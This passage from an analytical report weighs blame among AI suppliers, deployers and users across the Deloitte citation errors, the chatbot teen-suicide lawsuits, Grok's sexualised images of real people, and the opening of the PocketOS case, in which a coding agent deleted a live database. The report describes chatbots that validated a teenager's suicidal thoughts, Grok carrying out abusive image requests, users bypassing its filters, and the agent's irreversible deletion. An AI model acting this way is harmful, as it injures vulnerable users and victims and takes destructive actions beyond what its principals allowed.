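The coverage mentioned OpenAI's technology, but usually as a detail of what Deloitte had done. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1193* gives the developer only as "Large language model developers", and lists ten harmed parties, including Deloitte itself and "epistemic integrity". One exception is the OECD's AI-written summary, *Deloitte Refunds Australia After AI-Generated Report Errors* (2025), which attributes the errors to hallucinations from OpenAI's GPT-4o.

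Later cases have gone much the same way, with headlines naming the consultancies and not the makers of their software. A health report that Deloitte wrote for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, at a cost of nearly C$1.6 million, also contained false citations. *Watchdog says it can't investigate Deloitte over use of AI* (Brake, 2026) reports that the professional watchdog could not investigate the matter. KPMG withdrew a report on the benefits of AI that appeared to contain many AI fabrications, according to *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI* (The Irish Times, 2026). In October 2026, Western Australia asked Deloitte for its money back over a report on universities that contained fake references and wrong sums (Stanciuc, 2026, *WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report*).

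### The case for blaming the deployer

Deloitte had both the duty and the capacity to prevent the errors. It chose the tools, was paid for expert advice, and could have used a library catalogue to check in a few minutes whether a book existed. It cannot claim ignorance of the technology's limitations, since its own training covered them. OpenAI had no practical way to catch the fake footnotes that came from MyAssist, because Deloitte ran that platform in a private cloud so that outsiders could not read its prompts and answers.

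Rudge's more damaging criticism is that the corrected report replaced single fake references with five or more new ones, which suggests that the original claims had not rested on evidence. If he is right, a more accurate model would have made things worse in one respect, because it would have attached real references to the unsupported claims and nobody would have noticed. Deloitte maintains that the corrections did not affect its findings. The report needed more corrections in February 2026, according to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

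Blaming the deployer also helps the customer. Moffatt was able to win without a lawyer because the only question was whether an airline is responsible for its own website. If Rivers had accepted Air Canada's argument, Moffatt would have had to identify a software company, show that it owed a duty to a stranger, and prove that the software was at fault rather than the airline's set-up, which few people would do for $650.

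### The case for blaming the supplier

A model provider can test for the same mistake across millions of answers, while a deployer sees only its own mistakes. By 2025 it was widely known that language models invent references, and every consultancy, law firm and university using the same model had to check for them, much as each of the thirty pharmacies in the earlier example would have to pay a pharmacist. A supplier could help all its customers at once by training the model to leave a gap when a detail is missing, or by having the product look up each title before printing it.

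Deloitte's review is some evidence for this view. Trained staff checked the output, found some errors and missed others, including a book cited five times. Users who are warned to check everything would have to check more carefully than even an expensive consultancy did.

This is a good reason for suppliers to improve their models, but a weaker reason to shift much of the blame for these two cases onto them. Improving the models would have taken research and could not have removed every error. Deloitte could have looked up the footnotes, as any careful author does. Deloitte was also a supplier, since it could have built the automatic look-up into MyAssist. OpenAI perhaps deserves a modest share of the blame, more for ChatGPT, where it controlled the whole product, than for MyAssist. In the Air Canada case, nobody has identified the supplier, so it can't be assigned a share.

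The employment department received little blame, even though it published the report without noticing the false references and learned of them from a journalist. It had hired Deloitte because it wanted independent experts, and it would be odd to expect a client to redo work it has paid for.

### What an unnamed supplier learns

There is no public evidence that either case led any supplier to change anything. Model providers were trying to reduce invented facts long before Deloitte's report, so lower error rates since then would not show that the scandal had an effect.

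The recorded changes were all made further down the chain, by deployers and government buyers. Ars Technica found that Air Canada's chatbot appeared to be disabled within days of the ruling. Deloitte disciplined staff and told officials that it had not used AI to review the defective report. Australian officials told the large consultancies that they would have to disclose their use of generative AI on government contracts. Canada's federal procurement department now requires suppliers to disclose AI use in advance, according to Tech Newsday's *Ottawa stands by $1.1 million Deloitte contract despite firm's AI citation errors*.

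A supplier that nobody names loses no customers over the news coverage and does not have to answer senators' questions. It may not even hear about the error, because the complaint goes to the deployer and often stops there. Suppliers are much easier to identify when things go well. For example, Netomi's *WestJet Takes the Flying Experience Up a Notch with AI* advertises the chatbot company's work for one of Air Canada's rivals. A supplier that gets the credit but not the complaints could reasonably conclude that accidents are its customers' problem. A company cannot avoid blame this way when it both makes the model and shows its answers to the public, as Google does with the AI summaries that a German court has ruled on.

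But a deployer that has publicly taken the blame can still complain to its supplier in private, switch to a rival or insist on a contract that makes the supplier cover the cost. Deloitte is a large enough customer for these steps to hurt a supplier. Outsiders would rarely see them, so the lack of public evidence only weakly suggests that suppliers learned nothing.

Disclosure rules might make suppliers more visible if buyers start asking which model a consultant used and for what. They would have to ask about every tool, because the model disclosed in Deloitte's corrected report was the one used to read computer code.

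## Chatbots and teenage suicide: Character.AI, Google and OpenAI

Families suing over teenagers' suicides have pursued companies further up the supply chain, whereas nobody pursued the supplier in the Air Canada case and OpenAI's part in the Deloitte affair drew almost no comment. In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued both Character Technologies, the start-up whose chatbot her son had used, and Google. Ten months later Matthew and Maria Raine, a California couple, sued OpenAI, which had trained the model, built the app and offered it to the public. OpenAI had no supplier or business customer to blame, and instead blamed the way their son had used the product.

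Suicide rarely has a single cause, and no court has ruled on whether a chatbot caused either death. (People in the US who are having suicidal thoughts can call or text 988. Samaritans are on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland.)

### A start-up that left Google and came back

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas were Google engineers who worked on LaMDA, an early language model trained on dialogue. In 2021 they wanted to release it to the public, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. Some Google staff worried that people would read too much meaning into the model's words. The two engineers left that November to found Character Technologies and about a year later launched Character.AI, an app for chatting with artificial characters. Shazeer said in a 2023 interview that big companies faced too much "brand risk" to launch anything fun.

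This history comes mostly from Garcia's complaint, which the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised in its *Order* (2025) and had to treat as true at that stage of the case. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, was 14 when he began using the app in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. Garcia says he became dependent on them within a couple of months, withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and suspected social media. He died in February 2024, shortly after exchanging messages with one of the characters.

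Character Technologies was both model provider and app builder, and it ran the app for the public. Google had three connections to it:

- **Research:** The founders had developed the technology behind LaMDA at Google, and Garcia alleged that they also began building Character.AI's model there.
- **Cloud services:** From May 2023 Google supplied the specialised chips that ran the model. In return it received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares.
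- **The 2024 deal:** In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion for a licence to the start-up's model and rehired both founders. Shazeer became a co-lead of Gemini, Google's main AI model.

The deal's size drew a lot of attention, but it came five months after Setzer's death and the licence ran from the start-up to Google, so it can't show that Google supplied anything. It matters more to Garcia's theory that the founders set up a separate company to get around Google's safety rules and protect Google's brand, then returned to Google.

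### Why the court let the case against Google proceed

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed Character.AI. The app was available in both Google's and Apple's app stores, but Apple was not a defendant. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the claims against Google.

Conway accepted that Google might be liable as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm, or if it took a substantial part in fitting the component into a product that became defective as a result. Conway rejected the broadest version of this argument, saying that Google would not have supplied a component if the start-up had merely used technology like LaMDA, which Google had made public. Similarly, a drug company does not supply part of a generic pill whose maker copied its label. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed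 intellectual property to the design and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips. Conway thought this was enough. She contrasted it with a case in which another court had found that a company that designed car seats with the car's maker was not involved enough.

Conway also accepted that Google might have aided and abetted the start-up. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing, not just a failure to notice warning signs, and substantial help beyond routine business services. The Supreme Court had thrown out a similar claim against Twitter because the Islamic State group had used Twitter on the same terms as everyone else. In Conway's view, Google's cloud services were different because they were available only to sophisticated customers and catered to the start-up's needs. She pointed to Google's internal research on the dangers of its own models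 as evidence of knowledge.

That last step is the weakest. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, points out that the court could not yet consider what Google or the start-up had done about those dangers after 2021. If they had dealt with the concerns, or thought they had, Google would not have known that the product was defective. The reasoning also makes it easier to sue a company that studied the risks than one that never did. Google's staff wrote down their worries and Google declined to launch, as a careful company should, and the record of this became evidence against it.

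The defendants also argued that the US Constitution protects the chatbots' words as speech, as it does the words of video game characters. Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants further argued that Character.AI was a service, to which strict product liability does not apply. She ruled that the app was a product insofar as Garcia complained about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, and not about the ideas the characters expressed. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

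Matthew Bergman, one of Garcia's lawyers, told Law360 it was "historic" that Google could be liable for supplying the digital infrastructure (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Google strongly disagreed, and a spokesperson said it "did not create, design, or manage" any part of the app. Google also said it had no ownership stake, according to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*.

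A court filing on 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character Technologies, both founders and Google before a court had decided who was liable. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to Duffy in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. They did not disclose the terms. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, found no admission of liability in the filings. The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case, as JURIST reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

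### Google's share of the blame

Character Technologies deserves most of the blame if Garcia's account is accurate. It offered the app to children, let some characters insist they were real people, and promoted others as therapists. It could also see the conversations, and checking ages or responding to talk of self-harm would have cost little compared with the $193 million it raised in 2023.

Google's share of the blame depends on which of its roles is considered. Cloud suppliers generally know little about what their customers' users are saying, and blaming companies just for selling specialised chips to AI companies would make a few sellers responsible for most of the industry. But Google was not an ordinary supplier, because it had judged a similar product unsafe to release and then helped the same engineers run one. It could easily have made age checks a condition of the cloud contract.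 This seems to justify a modest share of the blame, though Google's known worry in 2021 was that people would misunderstand chatbots, which falls short of foreseeing a child's death.

The share would be much larger if the founders had left to take risks that Google did not want attached to its name. Shazeer's remark about brand risk is consistent with that motive, but equally consistent with his being tired of waiting for permission. The settlement came before any trial could test the evidence.

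### OpenAI and the misuse defence

Adam Raine was 16 when he died in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August 2025. Their law firm, Edelson (2026), says the chatbot made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The Raines also alleged that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet nobody intervened. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they alleged that OpenAI already had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If that is right, adding this safeguard would have cost OpenAI fairly little.

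In October 2025 the Raines added an allegation that OpenAI had twice loosened ChatGPT's rules on discussing suicide in the year before Adam died. That would shift their case from alleging carelessness towards alleging a deliberate choice.

In its November 2025 answer, OpenAI denied causing the death and argued that, to the extent anything caused it, Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had contributed. Its terms of use required users under 18 to have a parent's consent, and prohibited using the service for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help, that he had shown signs of risk for years before he used it, and that the family had quoted his conversations selectively. It gave the court fuller transcripts under seal.

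The public reaction was hostile. Many reports said OpenAI was blaming a dead boy. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing disturbing and said OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT the way it was designed to work.

The terms of use are a poor excuse on their own. OpenAI did not check ages or ask for parents' consent at sign-up, so it relied on a rule it did not enforce, much as Facebook relied on developers' promises. US courts also generally let minors back out of contracts. The party that breaks a rule may also not be the one that can prevent the harm. A ban on discussing self-harm does little to protect a user in crisis, who is least likely to be thinking about the terms.

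The misuse argument is more serious, because US product law does protect manufacturers from misuse they could not reasonably foresee. But they have to account for foreseeable misuse, just as car makers have to design for crashes. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million users, that is some 1.2 million people a week. The estimate came six months after Adam's death, but a company with that much traffic could have made it earlier, and it is hard to call something so common unforeseeable.

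OpenAI has a better argument about causation. If it is right about Adam's history and that ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to seek help, it is uncertain what would have happened without ChatGPT, or with a version that ended the conversation. Some clinicians worry that a chatbot that refuses to talk may leave a distressed person more alone. Someone could reasonably doubt that ChatGPT caused the death and still think OpenAI had a duty to handle the conversations better.

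The defence would also be stronger against a business than against a distressed 16-year-old. Suppose the start-up in the pharmacy example had signed terms requiring a pharmacist to review every answer about combining drugs, then switched the review off. Unlike the teenager, it would have understood the risk, agreed to prevent it and had staff who could do so.

OpenAI has made a related argument in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It told the court that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The gunman bears far more of the blame than Adam could, but OpenAI's share still depends on what it knew. In lawsuits over another shooting, Edelson's clients allege that OpenAI did nothing even when the attacker opened a second account and continued the same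 conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Altman apologised publicly.

### Later lawsuits

Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a 17-year-old, Amaurie Lacey. Fortune reported that four of these seven people had died by suicide. It also reported that the plaintiffs accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-4o model despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree with users.

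OpenAI then supported a petition to coordinate the Raines' case with the others, but the Raines opposed it. On 3 February 2026 a judge granted the petition and put all 12 cases on hold until a coordinating judge took over (Superior Court of California, County of San Francisco, *Order Re*, 2026). Coordination spares the courts from hearing the same arguments many times, but it delayed the Raines, whose case was the oldest.

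Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the proceedings, which comprised 33 lawsuits according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Plaintiffs' lawyers told him in July that there could be 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, an argument that mostly failed in Florida. At the start of December 2026, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI can be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

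Microsoft, OpenAI's longtime backer and cloud supplier, is also a defendant, as MLex noted in *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Its position is much like Google's in the Florida case. Lawyers who have won a ruling against one backer have reason to sue others, especially those with more money than the company that made the product.

States have also sued OpenAI, with Florida filing in June 2026 and eight more following on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. The states cite its age ratings of 12+ and 13+ as part of a façade. This approach resembles New Mexico's case against Meta. It helps the states because they can argue that OpenAI misled the public without having to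 prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

### Parents, schools and app stores

Headlines named the companies, including Google, unlike the suppliers in the Air Canada and Deloitte cases. Google was easy to include because it was a defendant and a household name. But the coverage often blamed the chatbot itself, as ABC7 News did in *Federal judge allows lawsuit that blames Bay Area company's AI chatbot*. A legal analyst in the same report called the case a cautionary tale for AI companies and for parents whose children talk to chatbots.

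In Garcia's case, the companies' lawyers argued that she had not shown that she monitored her son's use of technology, used parental restrictions or habitually read warnings. Conway replied that she knew of no authority requiring a parent to plead a history of heeding warnings. Garcia said that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known the dangers. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) mentions both parental oversight and the government's role in protecting minors as possible causes in these two cases. Its experiments suggest that people hold the user less responsible when they are told about a developer's role.

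The parents had limited ability to prevent these deaths. Setzer's parents had noticed the change in him, taken him to a therapist and confiscated his phone. ChatGPT had no parental controls while Adam Raine was using it, so his parents would have had to read his conversations over his shoulder. A warning system built by one company would have taken far less effort than millions of families watching every chat.

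Schools have attracted little blame. They come up in these cases mainly as the reason teenagers started using ChatGPT, often for homework. The plaintiffs' lawyers cite OpenAI's promotion of its products in American schools. A school that recommends a chatbot arguably acts as a deployer and owes its pupils some care, though it can't see what they type at home.

The app stores also received little blame. Character.AI was rated 12 and over until August 2024. Apple and Google could have questioned that rating, since they could see the app's description and reviews. Utah and Texas passed laws in 2025 requiring app stores to check ages, but these were general laws about children and apps, not responses to either death.

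Lawmakers have mostly focused on the chatbot companies. Garcia (2025) told a US Senate committee that chatbots' memory captured "a psychiatric profile of our kids" and quoted Shazeer's interviews as evidence of his priorities. Matthew Raine testified at the same hearing. Six weeks later, senators from both parties introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

### What the companies changed, and when

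| Date | Pressure on the company | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Character.AI** | | |
| August 2024 | Setzer had died in February, but nobody had sued | Dropped the 12+ age rating |
| October 2024 | Garcia's lawsuit | Announced pop-ups with a crisis line, reminders after an hour's use and stricter models for minors |
| December 2024 | Lawsuit by two Texas families | Separate model for teenagers |
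| March 2025 | Continuing lawsuits | Weekly activity reports for parents |
| October 2025 | FTC inquiry, Senate hearing, Senate bill | Said it would ban under-18s from open-ended chats and check ages |
| **OpenAI** | | |
| August 2025 | The Raines' lawsuit | Published a list of planned safeguards the same day |
| September 2025 | FTC inquiry, Senate hearing | Parental controls; announced software to estimate users' ages |
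| January 2026 | Seven more lawsuits | Began using the age software widely |

The early changes came soon after the lawsuits, and Futurism reported that Character.AI responded to the Florida ruling by emphasising its safety updates. But news stories about a lawsuit appear the day it is filed, so timing alone can't show whether the companies feared losing in court, bad publicity or both. OpenAI had also announced break reminders, and work with doctors on how ChatGPT should respond to distress, three weeks before the Raines sued, so some of the changes it listed were probably already under way.

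Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors looks more like a response to regulators than to Garcia's lawsuit. It came a year after Garcia sued and five months after Conway's ruling, but less than seven weeks after the FTC began its inquiry into seven companies' chatbots and one day after the Senate bill. The company's announcement mentioned both news reports and questions from regulators. Meta, which faced the same FTC inquiry but was not a defendant in either case, announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025. The press had also published damaging reports about its chatbots' conversations with children, so publicity may have mattered too.

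The lawsuits helped to produce the political pressure, so the causes can't be neatly separated. Garcia and Raine testified before the Senate largely because they had sued.

The speed of the changes weakens any claim that the companies could not have acted earlier. OpenAI released parental controls within five weeks of the Raines' suit. Character.AI said that minors were less than 10% of its users, so the ban probably slowed its growth somewhat but didn't threaten its business. The public can consider these later fixes when assigning blame, but US courts generally don't accept them as proof of negligence, because that would discourage companies from making them.

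These measures have limits. Nolan reported that the families' lawyers worried about the effect of suddenly cutting off teenagers who had become dependent on Character.AI. OpenAI's controls only work if parents know about them and link their accounts to their children's, so part of the job still falls to the family. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, died in April 2026, months after OpenAI introduced the controls and the age software. His father, who is now suing, said the family had thought he was safe.

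There is no public sign that Google changed the terms on which it sells cloud services to chatbot companies. Its settlement may have given it a reason to, but Google has not said how much it paid, if anything.

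## Grok's sexualised images: xAI, X, its users and the app stores

OpenAI's misuse argument, which it made about a teenager in distress, fits better when users set out to wrong other people. In the winter of 2025–26, many users asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of real people, mostly women and sometimes children, into sexualised images. Grok complied and posted the results publicly on X, the social network that Musk also controls.

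xAI was the model provider, and X was both deployer and platform. Apple and Google carried the X app and a separate Grok app in their stores. Grok had been part of X since December 2024, and anyone could summon it by mentioning its account in a reply. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, explain why this mattered. Making such an image used to take four steps: finding a tool, getting hold of a photo of the victim, generating the picture in private, and posting it somewhere. On X, a single public reply did all of it, often under the victim's own photo.

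### How many images

The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* dates the surge in sexualised images to 29 December 2025, when X offered users a feature for altering real photos. The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) counts more than 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days. It conservatively estimates that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

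The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British campaign group, used AI to help sort a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok made over 11 days. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sample, or 65%, were sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million. Almost two million of those showed women, fairly close to the newspaper's separate estimate.

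The same study's most alarming figure is an estimated 23,000 sexualised images of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. This estimate is based on only about 100 pictures in the sample, so chance alone could make it a fifth too high or too low, and it is hard to judge age from a picture. CCDH also did not check whether the people shown had consented, according to Particle's *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days*. Its overall total presumably includes some people who edited photos of themselves, but the episode was still large even with these limits on the data.

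X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January. On 14 January it added technical barriers to stop the feature from undressing real people, but the separate Grok app reportedly continued to do so.

The abuse on X shrank but did not stop. Fontana and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, sampled public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March and examined about 50,000 in which it made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as successful requests to sexualise a real person. Checks by human annotators lowered the estimate to about 1,500, or 3%. That is about 40 a day, and the sample covered only part of Grok's traffic. Nearly a quarter of the people targeted were private individuals.

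The fall from 65% to 3% overstates the change, because CCDH counted every sexualised image, while the Delft researchers counted only conversations in which a user asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and got one. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found such images still on Grok's platform.

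### Whom people blamed

X blamed the users. In early January its Safety account warned that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as if they had uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Musk also blamed users, although The Daily Aus' *Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* reports that he had at first joined in, reposting generated pictures of himself and others, including Bill Gates, in bikinis.

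The press blamed Musk's companies, with most headlines presenting Grok as the culprit and Musk as its owner. Further down, the articles mentioned the people who typed the requests. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) recounts that people suing xAI accuse it of leaving out standard safeguards and of training Grok on child sexual abuse material. Vergnolle, who has studied X's compliance with European law, thinks the safeguards "were removed, or never built", for the sake of speed, edginess and market value.

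On 9 January, US senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján urged Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until Musk dealt with the problem (Wyden's office, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*). Campaign groups made the same demand.

Regulators divided their attention between X and xAI, largely according to which company their laws could reach.

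| Authority | Target | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | X | Opened an investigation on 12 January 2026; narrowed it in October; had made no provisional finding by then |
| ICO, the UK data protection regulator | X and xAI | Opened an investigation on 3 February into the use of personal data |
| European Commission | X | Opened a formal case on 26 January; still undecided in early December |
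| French prosecutors | Musk | By March, suspected him of encouraging the controversy to raise X's value |
| California's attorney general | xAI | Opened an investigation in January and demanded that xAI stop |
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Grok | Blocked it in January and restored access within weeks |

Ofcom moved first among the larger regulators, writing to X on 5 January. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Digital Policy Alert (2026), a tracker of regulation worldwide, also lists an audit in February and March in which Ofcom's researchers tried X and Grok using their own test accounts. On 14 October, Ofcom dropped the parts of its case about protecting children from harmful content, at least for now, to concentrate on illegal content (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026).

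The reason was partly that X had fixed a different problem. Ofcom had found that accounts with no proof of age could sometimes reach pornography behind X's age barrier. X closed the gap when Ofcom raised it, but Ofcom noted that the gap was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Six days later Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, told MPs that X "has changed" (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). His remark is weak evidence about Grok, because X had also made Ofcom separate promises in May about hate and terrorist content.

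### The users' share and the companies' share

Under Malle and colleagues' path model, the users are the most blameworthy individuals. They acted intentionally, usually without an acceptable reason, against people who had only posted a photo. X was right that they deserved consequences. In the UK, sharing such images without consent was already illegal, and since 6 February 2026 it has also been an offence to create or request them.

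But blaming users does little good unless somebody catches them, and X was in the best position to do that because the requests were public posts from accounts on its own service. Its earlier record gives reason to doubt that it would. Fontana and colleagues cite a 2024 audit in which researchers reported non-consensual sexual images to X. Within three weeks, X had removed none of the images reported as non-consensual, but it quickly removed those reported for copyright infringement.

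xAI can't say it had no warning either. The technology news site 404 Media had reported in May 2025 that Grok would undress women in public on X, an article that *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technology behind such images, lists among its sources. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of that year. By the last quarter Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. Seven months after the first report, X made the editing easier.

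The companies can argue in their defence that no filter catches everything. 404 Media found a Telegram channel whose members kept finding new ways around Grok's limits. The Delft figure of 3% could be what remains after a company tries hard, but it could equally be what remains after a modest effort. The defence covers only the requests that got past the January limits, not the millions of images made before them. X took 11 days to put the feature behind a paywall and another five to restrict undressing, so prevention took little effort compared with the harm.

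The paywall is harder to defend than the later restrictions because it cut the number of people who could make the images but did nothing about the images themselves. According to one audit of 43 incidents that Fontana and colleagues discuss, X had begun to charge for the feature without dealing with the risk.

The users and Musk's companies both deserve a large share of the blame, and neither share reduces the other by much. A user chose each victim, and the companies built a tool that let a very large number of users publicly make sexualised images of people within days, then kept it running after the results were obvious.

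### A survey about platforms

In March 2026, the US polling company Verasight asked 1,000 American adults to rank four parties by their responsibility for harmful political content generated by AI systems. According to Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026), the platform where the content appeared was ranked first by 12%, second by 32%, third by 34% and fourth by 21%.

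The other 88% therefore put one of the remaining three parties first. Verasight's summary of the question gives figures only for the platform, so it does not show which of the three was ranked first most often. The summary's title also does not follow from the numbers, because a ranking shows only the order in which people blame the parties, and someone who puts the platform second may still think it very much to blame. About 45% put the platform in the top two, not far below the 50% that random answers would produce.

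In another question from the survey, 45% disagreed and 23% agreed that an AI system producing false and harmful political content should count as a speaker in its own right rather than a tool that humans use (Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026)). This suggests that most of those who took a side would hold a person or company responsible, but it doesn't show whether they would choose the user or the developer.

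The finding carries over to Grok's images only weakly. Americans disagree about which political content is harmful, and many of them dislike the idea of platforms policing it, whereas hardly anyone defends sexualised images of children. The question also describes a platform as the place where somebody posted the content. That suits a social network whose users upload pictures they made elsewhere. On X, the platform's own chatbot made the picture and its own account posted it. A respondent who ranked platforms third for political content could quite consistently put X first here. (Other polls, covered later, ask about blame for AI more broadly.)

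### One owner, fewer excuses

If X had licensed its chatbot from an unrelated company, the two could have blamed each other, like the start-up and the model provider in the pharmacy example. Because Musk controlled both X and xAI, neither could credibly do so, which left X with only its users to blame.

Blame was easy to place partly because of Grok's ownership and partly because its images were public. Journalists and campaigners could count them within weeks, whereas teenagers' conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT stayed private until their families sued. The separate Grok app is a partial test of whether this visibility mattered. It had the same model and owner, but people used it in private, and it got much less attention even though it reportedly continued to undress people in images after X had restricted the feature.

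Grok and X have the same owner, which made it easier for the press to assign blame than for regulators. On 3 February Ofcom (2026) said that the UK's Online Safety Act mainly covers search services, pornography and services where users share content with each other. If Grok makes a sexualised image and posts it on X, the Act applies to X. If the Grok app makes the same image in a private chat, the Act generally applies only if the image is pornographic, and then mainly requires an age check. Ofcom said that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the standalone app, but was considering a case about age checks.

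The European Commission's case rests on X's duties under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. These duties cover Grok because it is built into the platform and, as SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) puts it, "developed by the provider of X". Vergnolle found that X's three annual risk reports had never mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one of them rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". Common ownership made it obvious to the public that Grok was X's responsibility, but no regulator objected to its omission from the reports until after the scandal.

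The EU has since added a rule that applies regardless of who owns the platform. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026), from 2 December 2026 the rule bans AI systems designed to make non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material, and systems sold without reasonable measures to stop them producing such content. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are much use if the Commission can't enforce the ones it already had.

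### Did pressure on the app stores work?

Apple took no public action. Neither it nor Google published a reply to the senators, and both apps stayed in the stores. In April, NBC News obtained Apple's letter to the three senators, which indicated that the company had acted privately.

Apple had contacted the teams behind X and Grok after receiving complaints. It reviewed their updates and decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but that Grok had not, according to the letter quoted in iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff*. Apple rejected the Grok update and warned that it could remove the app. xAI made more changes, and Apple approved a later version (The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*).

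This is decent evidence that an app store can force a change. It is Apple's own account, and Apple had an interest in looking firm, but its claim to have rejected an update is specific and xAI could have contradicted it. Apple's action also mattered because Ofcom could not reach the standalone app. Apple needed to show only that the app broke the store's rules, not that xAI had broken any law.

The senators' part in this is less certain. Apple said complaints had prompted it to act, and the news coverage alone might have been enough. X made its changes while Ofcom was opening its case and Indonesia and Malaysia were blocking Grok, so nobody can say how much Apple contributed. The result was also modest. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) notes that users could easily get around some of the changes, and the June investigation found many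 remaining problems.

Apple and Google deserve a small share of the blame. They did not make the images and could not see the requests, and removing X would have cut off many people who had never misused Grok. Users could also have reached X and Grok through a web browser. But the stores knew about the problem by early January at the latest, and rejecting an update takes almost no effort.

Apple's secrecy was a mistake. For three months, critics blamed Apple for inaction when it had acted, because it had kept its action secret. More importantly, other developers never learned that an app like Grok could be removed from the store, so the threat put pressure on only one company.

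## The PocketOS database deletion: Anthropic, Cursor, Railway and the customer

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Four separate companies were involved, whereas Grok's model, chatbot and social network all had the same owner.

Anthropic was the model provider, because the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Anysphere, the start-up that makes Cursor, was the app builder. Cursor turns a model into an agent that can write code and run commands. SpaceX later bought Cursor, according to the newsletter Stratechery. Railway, a cloud host, was the platform that stored the data. PocketOS was the deployer, and its customers, the rental firms, had not chosen Anthropic, Cursor or Railway.

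### Nine seconds

Jer Crane, PocketOS's founder, told the story on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's official reply, agreed with him about the command and the access token, so the outline is fairly secure:

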